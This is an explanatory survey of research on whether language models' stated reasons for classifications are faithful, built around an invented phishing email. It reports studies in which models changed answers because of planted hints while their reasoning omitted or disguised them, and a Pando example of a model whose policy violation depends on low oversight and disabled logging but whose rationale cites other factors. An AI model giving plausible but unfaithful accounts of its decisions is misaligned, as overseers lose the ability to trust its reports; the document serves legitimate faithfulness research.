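# Can the reasons language models give for their classifications be verified?

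## What is a rationale for a classification, and what does it mean to verify one?

Classification means assigning an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, software on a news site may sort comments into abusive and acceptable ones. The class a system assigns is called its label or, usually in security work, its verdict. Older classifiers return a label and perhaps a score. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, can also write out reasons for the label. A rationale is any natural-language reasons that a model displays for a label, whether it wrote them before or after the label.

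The reasons matter because people act on them. An analyst who learns that an email is phishing (an attempt to trick the reader into handing over passwords, money or bank details) still has to decide what to block and whether to escalate the case. A programmer who learns that a function is vulnerable needs to know what to patch. If the label is correct but the reason is wrong, the analyst can block the wrong thing or the programmer can patch the wrong code.

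Checking a reason is harder to pin down than checking a label, though. There are at least five things one might want to know about a rationale, and it can do well on some of them while failing others. An invented email makes this easier to see. Dana works at a company called Northfield and receives this message:

> From: Northfield Payroll (an address at a free webmail service)
>
> Subject: Please verify your bank details
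>
> Hello Dana, we could not match your bank details to our records. Please verify them in the payroll portal before 5 pm on Friday, or your salary will arrive late.

The link in the message displays the address of Northfield's real payroll portal, but it opens a page on another domain, northfield-pay-verify, which the company does not own. There is no attachment, and the spelling is faultless. The message is phishing. A model labels it phishing and displays this rationale:

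> The sender uses the name Northfield Payroll but writes from a free webmail address. The link displays the company portal's address but opens a different domain. The threat of a late salary pushes the reader to enter bank details in a hurry.

### Before the label, after it, or quoted from the input

The distinction between reasons written before a label and reasons written after it goes back to *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). The task was to label pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the PredictAndExplain setup, a classifier picked the label and a text generator then wrote an explanation, starting from the label word. In ExplainThenPredict, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network picked the label from that explanation alone.

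Explaining first lowered label accuracy slightly, from 83.96% to 81.59%, but produced better explanations. The researchers graded outputs for the first 100 test pairs by hand. Among the pairs that PredictAndExplain had labelled correctly, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct. ExplainThenPredict reached 49.8%, or 64.27% with a stronger text generator. These were small networks, and the team had tuned PredictAndExplain for label accuracy alone, so the results are weak evidence about current models. They are still an early measurement of how often a correct label comes with a wrong, invented or unsupported reason.

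*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) identifies the explain-first arrangement with what researchers now call chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The second network of 2018 received only the explanation, but a current model that reasons about Dana's email still has the email as input when it gives the label, so it can produce a label that doesn't depend on the reasons it wrote.

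A model can also explain its classification by quoting the input. For Dana's email it might return "verify them in the payroll portal" and "your salary will arrive late". *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons, calls such snippets "rationales". Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, prefer "highlights" and relay the objection that the older word suggests a human-like intent the system may not have. Software can instantly confirm that a quotation occurs in the email. But some reasons lie outside the input. The fact that Northfield does not own northfield-pay-verify appears nowhere in the email, so a model that may only quote cannot give this reason, which is probably the best one available.

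All of these forms differ from the reasoning that providers keep hidden. Many current models produce a long working text before they answer, and the companies that run them mostly withhold it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on many Claude models it is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also hides the raw text and provides a summary on request. The raw text is not hidden in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives developers guidance on passing along the raw text from one such family.

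Hidden reasoning complicates the distinction between reasons written before the label and reasons written after it. Even if the three sentences about Dana's email appear above the word "phishing" on the analyst's screen, the model may have already chosen the label in its hidden reasoning and written the displayed reasons afterwards. The analyst cannot tell from the order on the screen whether this happened.

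### Five questions about one rationale

Is the rationale convincing? Plausibility is the name for how convincing a rationale seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. The three sentences about Dana's email do well here. So would these:

> The attached invoice contains a macro that installs malware. The text is full of the spelling mistakes typical of phishing.

A reader who has not opened the email has no reason to prefer the first version. But the email has no attachment and no spelling mistakes, so this variant fails on grounding, which is whether each statement is supported by the input or by other evidence that someone can inspect. Unlike judging plausibility, checking grounding requires the analyst to compare each statement with its evidence: the sender's address in the message header, the link's true destination in the message source, and the domain's ownership in a registration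 record. A bad reason can also do harm when the label is right. Because of the invented attachment, the analyst searches Dana's computer for malware while the link stays live in everyone else's inbox.

Statements can be true and still go nowhere:

> The message concerns payroll. It sets a deadline of Friday at 5 pm.

Legitimate payroll reminders do the same. A rationale is sufficient if a second reader can recover the label from it alone. These two sentences are not sufficient, because a reader who saw only them could not tell which label the model had given. Camburu and colleagues noticed this problem in their own data. The explanation "A woman is a person" fits a pair in which "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park", but it fits equally well when the second sentence denies that anyone is there.

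Anyone who tests for sufficiency has to make sure the rationale does not simply contain the label. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, delete the explicit answer from the reasoning before a second model reads it. They also call their measure permissive, since reasoning can point to an answer even when steps are missing. The measure is permissive in a worse way for the email, because a second model could infer "phishing" from the macro even though the macro was invented.

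Suppose Northfield's engineers replace the webmail address in the email with the real payroll address and repair the link so that it opens the real portal. The model still labels the email "phishing". They then delete every occurrence of the word "verify" from the original message, and the label changes to "legitimate". The label therefore depended on the word "verify", not on the address and the link, which the rationale puts first. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what actually led the model to its label. This rationale has low faithfulness, even though it is convincing, is true of the original email, and supports the label.

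In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, meaning whether it gives the model's real grounds, from its plausibility, meaning whether it convinces people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, will take the explanation for the model's real grounds. In such a setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also think a strict yes-or-no standard is unproductive, because every explanation simplifies and so never matches the model exactly. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

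In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) apply this argument to language models that explain themselves. They imagine a model that cites blood counts and hormone levels when it predicts epilepsy, but bases the prediction on the weekday of the appointment. A physician would find the cited reasons reassuring. Agarwal and colleagues expect models' explanations to be more plausible than faithful because developers train the models first on human writing, then on ratings from people who reward answers that seem coherent. Neither stage rewards a model for reporting what drove its output. This argument is about incentives, and measuring the gap in practice takes experiments that alter inputs or rationales and check whether the label changes.

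A faithful rationale for Dana's email would have been "The message contains the word 'verify'". Few analysts would find that persuasive, and it gives them nothing to block. The engineers would find it very useful, because it shows that the detector will also flag honest messages. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the right balance between faithfulness and persuasiveness depends on the use. They note that a student learning factorials needs a clear worked calculation more than an account of the model's internals.

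The remaining question only becomes interesting when the label might be wrong. Let the model call Dana's email legitimate, and compare two rationales:

> The message addresses Dana by name, has no attachment and contains no spelling mistakes.

> The link opens the company's own payroll portal.

Every statement in the first rationale is true, but the selection is misleading, and a busy reader will probably accept the label. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, lists this kind of cherry-picking among the flaws that appear when researchers force a wrong verdict on a model and collect its justifications. The others include logical errors, invented evidence and justifications that point to a different verdict. The second rationale is false, but anyone who hovers over the link can see that and reject the wrong label. This makes it the more useful rationale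 here, even though it is less grounded. The term "error verifiability" refers to whether a rationale helps a reader tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is nearly all that matters to a person deciding a single case, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant. In their main example, an AI system claims that a maze has a path to the exit and draws it, and a person can check the path in seconds by tracing it. They contrast this with a system that highlights the words that most influenced its reading of a review, which gives the person nothing comparable to check. The link in Dana's email can be checked like the path, while a remark about urgent tone is more like the highlighted words. Fok and Weld add that a broken path does not show that the maze has no exit. Phishing has a similar asymmetry, because one mismatched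 link can be nearly enough to show that a message is phishing, but no single fact is enough to show that it is honest.

Jacovi and Goldberg would agree that usefulness and faithfulness are distinct, but they draw a different lesson, that better decisions by users are no evidence of faithfulness. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight misreported what the model had relied on. The two positions are compatible because an analyst deciding about this email today has a different job from engineers deciding whether to keep the detector. Fok and Weld allow that faithful explanations may help the engineers.

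### Several meanings of "verifiability"

Researchers have used "verifiability" for more than one of these properties, which can mislead readers who compare results across papers. Fok and Weld mean that a person can determine whether the answer is correct. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "error verifiability" in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They are also concerned with correctness, and they consider only the justification that the user sees, not hidden reasoning. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, define Verifiability as the share of questions on which a second model gives the same answer as the first after reading its reasoning, even if that answer is wrong.

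| Work | What "verifiable" means there | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| Fok and Weld | A person can determine whether the answer is correct | Error verifiability |
| Zhu and colleagues | The displayed justification helps a rater judge whether the answer is correct | Error verifiability |
| Yu and colleagues | The reasoning leads an outside model to the same answer | Sufficiency |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | A second model, given the question and the reasoning, repeats the first model's answer | Sufficiency, loosely, since the second model also sees the question |

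The two standards differ most when the label is wrong. A rationale that leads a second reader to the same mistaken label, "legitimate", succeeds by Aggarwal and colleagues' standard but fails by Zhu and colleagues'.

### Scores for labels and for agreement

Two figures describe the labels themselves: recall, the share of true threats that a system flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. Say 1,000 emails reach Northfield in a day and 50 are phishing. A detector that flags 45 of the 50 has a recall of 90%. If it also flags 19 of the 950 harmless emails, its false positive rate is 2%, but 19 of the 64 flags an analyst reviews, nearly a third, are wrong.

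Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two analysts each call 10 of 100 emails phishing and agree on 90 of the 100, their observed agreement is 90%. Chance alone would give them 82%, because both label most emails as legitimate. Their kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

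Many studies of rationales replace one of the human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. How closely the judge agrees with humans depends on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues had three language models and 19 undergraduates judge whether answers to maths problems were correct. When the models saw only the answer and could not reason before judging it, their agreement with the students was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.065. Kappa rose to 0.481 when the models could reason first, and was about 0.5 when they saw the justification.

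The choice of judge matters as well. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three strong judge models on checklists for research and coding tasks and found that their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the research tasks and 20.6% on the coding tasks. A common mistake was to treat partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement. A judge that makes this mistake could decide that Dana's email supports the statement "the link displays the company portal's address and opens a different domain" after confirming only that the link displays the portal's address.

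## How can one test whether a rationale reflects what decided the label?

Most tests of faithfulness work like the Northfield engineers' edits to Dana's email. A researcher finds out by experiment what changes the label, then checks whether that factor appears in the rationale.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) says a factor has influence if changing it changes the model's decision, and a faithful explanation mentions only the factors that have influence, and all of them. A rationale can therefore fail by omitting a factor that mattered or by citing one that didn't, and most tests are much better at catching one of these failures than the other. Nobody can write the correct explanations in advance, because they depend on what a particular model did with a particular input.

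### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues started this line of work with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models' answers shifted towards the bias while their chains of thought did not mention it. The equivalent for Dana's email would be to add the line "Our head of security thinks this one is legitimate" above the message. If the label changes from phishing to legitimate, but the rationale mentions only the polite greeting and the missing attachment, it has left out what changed the label.

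Chen and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Where a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. The procedure had four steps:

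1. Each model answered 498 questions with no hint. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.
2. Each model answered the questions again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed in that option, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Others presented the option as the contents of an answer key, and one simply moved it to the top of the list.
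3. Young kept only the cases where the answer had changed and the new answer was the hinted one.
4. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the chain of thought and decided whether the answer depended on the hint there. A passing mention was not supposed to count.

The score is then

faithfulness rate = influenced cases whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases.

The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 influenced cases, or 69.7% (a different way of scoring the same cases gave 82.6%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint, from 35.5% for the hint about the model's own earlier answer to 53.9% for the professor hint and 79.4% for the supposedly stolen answer key.

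Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. It scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser criterion for acknowledgment. I would not read much into either number on its own.

 

In a separate, cruder count, Young searched for keywords related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an analyst who sees only the final answer would learn about the hint far less often than one who can also read the reasoning.

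Young counted only the cases where the answer changed, which matters a great deal. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models and reports that they acknowledged planted hints in just 20.7% of 1,908 baseline trials. But that rate includes trials where the hint had no visible effect. In one of them, the question was what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and gave its reasons without mentioning the tag. That explanation is not clearly unfaithful, because the tag did not determine the answer. Across the main experiment's three sets of instructions, models gave the hinted answer 1,281 times and mentioned the hint in 899 of those cases, about 70%. Even this figure is hard to compare with Young's, since one set of instructions told the models to report any hints.

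Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4% of the baseline replies were yes. Mehta concludes that the omissions were deliberate, but this evidence is weak because the question was leading. When Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that contained none, they reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials. In a separate comparison, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Asking models to disclose what influenced them can therefore distort both their reports and their answers.

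When a rationale mentions the planted cue, this shows only that it reports that cue. It may still omit other influences that the researcher did not think to plant, such as the word "verify". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that the same model can give different outputs for an identical input, so a changed answer does not prove that the hint changed it. Young used settings meant to make the outputs repeatable, but ran each question without a hint only once. Running each question many times with and without the hint would separate the hint's effect from ordinary variation.

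### Contradictions on ordinary prompts

Exam questions with planted hints are artificial, and a model might be more faithful when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested this without hints, using 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", filtered so that giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction. Fifteen frontier models answered each question ten times, with reasoning.

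One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that the river lies south of the salt flat in 198 of 200 responses. In the response that the researchers print, it reasoned from the hemispheres the two places are in. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 responses. In the printed response to that question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks acceptable on its own, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing them.

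Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The correct answer to the question with the lower accuracy had to go against that lean. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.49%, followed by Claude Haiku 3.5 with 7.42%. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget 0.04%, which was two pairs. When the researchers collected far more responses for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

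These rates are much lower than the omission rates for planted hints, but the two are not directly comparable. Young divides by the number of cases where a hint changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by the total number of pairs, most of which probably gave the model no reason to contradict itself. The low rates also do not show that the remaining rationales were faithful, because a model can answer both questions consistently for reasons it never states.

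Some of the contradictions may have an innocent explanation, since changing the order of a question may change which facts the model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain all of them, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the model's internal activity before the reasoning began. They present this evidence as preliminary. A security team could run a version of the test by asking "Is this email phishing?" and "Is this email legitimate?" in separate sessions and comparing the reasons whenever both answers are no.

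### Editing the input

A researcher can make small edits throughout an input and see which ones change the label, rather than planting a cue that ought to be irrelevant. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) introduced a counterfactual test in which software inserts a word into the text. If the label changes and the new explanation does not mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

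The weakness is easy to exploit. A model that repeats the whole email as its rationale will always mention the inserted word, and so will never fail. In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel and co-workers therefore proposed the correlational counterfactual test, or CCT, which asks whether rationales mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. Let M be 1 if the rationale written after the edit contains the inserted word, and 0 if it does not. Let C be the size of the word's effect on the model's probabilities for the classes:

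C = ½ × the sum, over all classes, of |probability after − probability before|

CCT = corr(M, C) = cov(M, C) / (standard deviation of M × standard deviation of C)

Suppose a new word in Dana's email lowers the probability of "phishing" from 0.95 to 0.60 and raises the probability of "legitimate" from 0.05 to 0.40. The label stays the same, but C is 0.35, so the CCT still registers the effect. A CCT score of 1 means that mentions of inserted words in the rationales perfectly track those words' influence on the probabilities, and a score of 0 means that the mentions carry no information about that influence.

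Many commercial models do not reveal their class probabilities. Siegel and colleagues got round this in 2025 with a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which replaces C with D, a variable that is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. An invented example shows why the correlation matters. Two detectors each receive 100 inserted words, and 20 of the words change the label:

| Detector | Mentions among the 20 words that changed the label | Mentions among the 80 that did not | Counterfactual test | phi-CCT |
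|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.375 |
| Wordy | 18 | 72 | 90% | 0 |

The wordy detector looks much better on the original test, but it mentions nine words in ten whether they matter or not.

Siegel and colleagues ran all three versions on 62 models, with 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. The phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original test accounted for 6%. Larger models scored higher. Models trained to follow instructions had no clear advantage over models that imitated human explanations, and the differences were often due to length, since longer explanations mention more of the input.

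The test inserted single adjectives and adverbs, and software checked whether the explanation contained the inserted word or a form of it. The software would miss a synonym, and would give credit to an explanation that said "this word is irrelevant". The test also works poorly when an input contains several reasons that are each enough for the label. If Dana's email has a false link and a false sender address, changing either one may not change the label, although the model relies on both. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) also object in *NeuroFaith* that after an edit, the model may base its new label on some other part of the text, so the inserted word may not be the whole reason for the change.

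Siegel and colleagues are also cautious about the good scores of large models, because a commonsense task may have only one natural way to reach the answer. A model that has learned to write what a person would say would then describe its own reasons correctly by coincidence. Its explanations would be wrong when it relies on something a person would not accept, and those are the cases that worry an auditor most.

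Other researchers let the model propose the edit. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checks whether a model can still make its prediction without the words it called important. It also asks the model to rewrite a text to get a different label, then checks whether the model gives the rewrite that label. In the rewriting test, Llama 2 and Mistral were consistently faithful only for film reviews, and Falcon never did well.

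A broader test is whether a rationale helps someone predict what the model will do with a different input. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models made such predictions with and without the explanations. Explanations from every model tested improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. This is some of the better evidence that rationales contain information about how a model decides. The improvement is an average, though, and individual explanations can still mislead. In one dilemma about a car and pedestrians, swapping the pedestrians' genders led a model to swerve, contrary to its own explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 failed similarly on the same question.

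### Editing the reasoning

If a model writes its reasons before the label, a researcher can also alter the reasons and see whether the label follows. Lanham and colleagues developed this approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using Claude models. Each of their edits checks something different:

- They truncated the reasoning and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stays the same after an early cut, the later steps probably did not decide it.
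- They inserted a mistake. If the model reaches the same answer anyway, it may not be using the steps it wrote.
- They paraphrased the text. If the answer changes although the meaning has not, something in the exact wording was doing work that a human reader would miss.

They found that the influence of the reasoning on the answer varied widely between tasks, so one can infer little about phishing from a result for arithmetic. Yu and colleagues have since developed a score called CIR that is based on truncation.

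However, an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may not have used the reasoning or may have corrected the inserted mistake. A changed answer shows that the label depends on the reasoning, but not why the model wrote that reasoning. Suppose the note from the head of security leads a model to write three innocent-looking reasons for calling Dana's email legitimate, and the model then bases its label on those reasons. Corrupting the reasons will change the label, so the rationale passes the test even though it doesn't mention the note.

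The method also needs access that users often lack, since it does not work on reasoning that a provider hides. It cannot test a rationale written after the label either, because changing that rationale cannot affect a label the model has already given.

In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained five language models to imitate a decision tree, so the correct procedure was known. A decision tree works through a fixed series of comparisons, such as "is the first number above 0.56?", until it reaches a class. On request, a model gave either the class alone or an explanation that went through the comparisons and ended with a class. It produced the two separately, so neither could influence the other.

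When the tree was seven comparisons deep and the model did no prior reasoning, 97.5% to 99.5% of its explanations ended in the correct class, but only 45% to 52% of its direct labels were correct, about the rate of a coin toss. The model described the tree almost perfectly in its explanations but evidently did not use it to choose the labels. A reader who saw a correct label beside one of these explanations would have had no way to notice that the label was correct by luck.

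Cahlik and colleagues then had the models first write a compact list of the intermediate decisions, and generate both the label and the explanation from that list. The label and explanation now agreed in at least 99.5% of cases, including when they were wrong. Accuracy was between 71.5% and 87.5%. To check that the list was responsible, the researchers randomly flipped decisions in the lists from one model, Llama 3 8B. Almost all the changes carried over into both the label and the explanation.

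This is fairly direct evidence that one piece of text can control both a label and its rationale. But the researchers give no exact rate for the flips, and the models had learned to copy these compact lists during training. Free-form reasoning about an email may not control the label and rationale in the same way.

### Comparing what drives the label with what drives the rationale

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) introduces CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the input contributes to the model's label with how much it contributes to the words of the rationale. The method does not look for particular words there.

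The calculation uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who act together. The players here are the words of the input. The value for a word, φ, is its average effect on the output when it joins different combinations of the other words. Dividing by the total makes the values comparable:

rᵢ = φᵢ / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

This gives one list of contributions, r, for the label. The same calculation for each word of the explanation, averaged over the explanation, gives a second list, e. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

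CC-SHAP = Σᵢ rᵢeᵢ / (√Σᵢ rᵢ² × √Σᵢ eᵢ²)

The score ranges from −1, when the input words push the label and the explanation in opposite directions, to 1, when the words contribute to both in the same proportions. In a simplified version of Dana's email, "verify", the sender's address and the link might contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the label, but 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the explanation. The score would be about 0.32, because the label depends mostly on "verify" while the explanation depends mostly on the address and the link.

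This method needs no hand-chosen edits and gives each explanation a graded score, which has made it attractive for applied work, including on phishing. But there is no natural threshold below which a rationale counts as unfaithful, and the score ignores what the explanation says. A model could call an email phishing because of its link and then write "the link is safe", and the score would still be high because the model drew on the link both times. Bhan and colleagues criticize the whole family of methods for comparing which parts of the computation were active while overlooking what those parts mean. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves argue that the existing tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness to its inner workings.

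### Looking for the stated reasons inside the model

NeuroFaith, the method of Bhan and colleagues, tries to close that gap. A second language model first extracts the concepts that a rationale names as reasons. The researchers then test whether each concept affects the label inside the model. The score is simple:

NeuroFaith score = named concepts that affect the label / all named concepts

For classification, they test a concept by erasing it. They take texts with and without the concept, record the model's internal activity on both sets, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that stands for the concept. They then subtract this direction, at increasing strength, while the model processes the text, and fit a straight line to the probability of the label. If the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero, the concept gets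 no credit. (The printed formula gives credit for positive slopes, although erasing a concept that supports the label should lower its probability, so the sign convention is unclear.)

Suppose a model labels a news article "business" and its rationale names company earnings, share prices and government policy. If only earnings and share prices turn out to affect the label, the score is two thirds, the fraction of named factors that affect the label.

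Bhan and colleagues tried this on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, and on Ledgar, a harder collection of legal texts. These are the average scores for rationales that accompanied correct labels:

| Model | AG News | Ledgar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 94.8% |

On legal texts, an average of over 40% of the concepts that the Gemma models cited for their correct labels had no measurable influence on those labels. Some of the unfaithful rationales on AG News cited business concepts for the label "world", or world concepts for the label "business". Larger models were not consistently more faithful, unlike in the word-insertion tests of Siegel and colleagues. This is weak evidence against their result, because the study tested only four models and used a completely different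 measure.

NeuroFaith checks only the concepts that a rationale names. If Dana's rationale cites the address and the link, and both have a small effect, the rationale scores 100% even though "verify" mostly decided the label. A planted-cue test, by contrast, can detect that a rationale omits the cue, but it can't check the other reasons the rationale gives. NeuroFaith also needs access to the model's internals and a prepared list of concepts with labelled examples, and Bhan and colleagues kept only inputs whose concepts they could detect inside the model. The method therefore can't be used on most commercial models, and it probably can't check reasons too unusual to be on the list.

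### Models with a known rule

None of these tests can be checked on an ordinary model, because nobody knows the model's true reasons. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore built 720 small models with known rules. They trained each one to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields of information, using a decision tree that relied on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason. Another third learned to give a false rule based on entirely different fields, and the rest received no training in explanation.

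In one illustration, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The decision depends on low oversight, disabled logging and high risk, but the false rationale cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score. All three cited factors are true of the case, so checking them against the input would not show that the rationale is false.

Zhong and colleagues gave a language model ten of each model's decisions and asked it to predict others. With the true rationales, the predictor was right 81.8% of the time, against 73.0% without them. With the false rationales, it was right 73.1% of the time, against 75.0% without them. This supports the idea behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that faithful rationales improve predictions. But the drop from false rationales was small and could be noise, so a prediction test of this size may not reliably distinguish misleading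 rationales from useless ones.

The same models can be used to test methods that examine a model's internals. When the rationales were false or absent, methods that measure how sensitive the output is to each field improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points. Several other popular techniques gave no reliable benefit, because their readings depended mostly on which field was being examined and hardly at all on whether the model used that field in its decision. This is a reason to doubt any test that treats the presence of a concept inside a model as proof that the concept affected the decision. NeuroFaith's erasure method avoids this mistake, but NeuroFaith's version for multi-step factual questions does not, because it only checks whether the concept is present.

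The ground truth has limits even here. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that matched their rule on more than 95% of validation cases, but they do not claim that the models contain an explicit tree. The models were also small, with about 2 billion parameters, and the inputs were labelled fields. The relevant features in a real email have no labels, so the engineers have to guess which features to test before they can find out whether the rationale left them out.

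## How reliable are the faithfulness tests?

Once researchers have found something that changes the label, they still have to check whether the rationale cites it as an influence. They usually use software for this because there are thousands of rationales, and the result depends on which software they choose.

### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, went back to the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me* in which a hint had changed a model's answer, and scored them in three ways. A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", counted 74.4% of the cases as faithful. Young then passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote, and the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, the stricter judge from the original study, gave 69.7%. The highest and lowest rates are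 12.9 percentage points apart, although the reasoning texts were identical. (The keyword figure is the shakiest of the three, because the paper's own breakdown by kind of hint works out at about 82%.)

The methods disagree because a rationale can mention a cue without admitting that the label relied on it. Suppose the note from the head of security has changed the label on Dana's email from phishing to legitimate, and the model writes:

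> The head of security considers this message legitimate. I checked the greeting and the attachments myself and came to the same conclusion.

A keyword search finds "head of security" and counts the rationale as faithful. A judge asked whether the note was a reason for the label will probably answer no, because the rationale presents the label as the result of an independent check. Both methods would accept "I am calling this legitimate because the head of security has cleared it".

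Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for testing faithfulness, because the researcher already knows that adding the note changed the label, which makes the claim of an independent check misleading. The looser reading is still useful, since an analyst who sees the note mentioned at least learns that it was in the input.

The disagreement was largest for hints about someone's opinion or the model's own earlier answer:

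| Hint | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Supposedly stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| "Grader" hint | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For the professor hint, the panel method and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of the 2,034 cases. But the panel method accepted nearly every rationale as faithful and Sonnet accepted about half, so they would agree on 53.7% of cases by chance, and kappa is only 0.06. In 883 cases only the panel method counted the rationale as faithful, and in two cases only Sonnet did.

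Sonnet applied a looser standard to metadata hints. In an example Young gives, it counted a remark about the "expected format" of an answer as an implicit reference to the hint. A model could easily write that phrase without having seen any hint, so a judge told what to look for may be too quick to count such remarks as references.

The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel method, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth with the panel to third with Sonnet.

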